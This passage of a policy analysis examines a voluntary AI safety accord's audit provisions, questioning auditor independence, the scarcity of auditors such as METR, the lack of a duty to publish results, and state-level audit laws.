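National Law Review reasonably answers part of this criticism by arguing that detailed technical rules could quickly become obsolete, while a requirement for effective controls and independent testing would last longer. The signatories also promised to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices. But a standard can last without prescribing technical safeguards. It could, for instance, require auditors to have access to unreleased models, choose which records they read and report every serious alert that staff did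 not act on.

The audited company also chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor that wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient, and the Accord does not define "independent". Public companies choose and pay their financial auditors too, but federal law sets independence rules for those auditors, a regulator inspects their work, and investors can sue them. AI auditors are not yet subject to anything equivalent. National Law Review says an auditor selected by the company can still do a meaningful review, but that its credibility will depend on safeguards for its independence and on how much it may examine.

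Qualified auditors may also be scarce. OpenAI and Anthropic turned to METR within days of each other. If the same few organizations audit most of the industry, they could compare companies and develop a common method without waiting for someone else to write one. They would also have more to lose from offending a client.

Finally, companies have no duty to publish the results, as PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House’s Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* noted. Some secrecy about a company's defenses is justified, and companies have published a good deal voluntarily. Anthropic disclosed break-ins that two of the victims had not noticed, and METR's report on OpenAI is public.

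Those disclosures are weaker evidence of what companies would reveal after routine audits. OpenAI came forward only after Hugging Face had announced the attack, and Anthropic started looking because of OpenAI. A company will face much less public pressure to reveal a serious weakness that an auditor has found but nobody has exploited. A short public statement could give the auditor's name, the systems examined, the number of serious problems and whether the company had fixed them, while revealing little that would help an attacker.

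State law may be the quickest route to binding audits. Trump opposes federal legislation, and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the September meeting, has also called for voluntary commitments. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, unless Congress overrides the requirement first.
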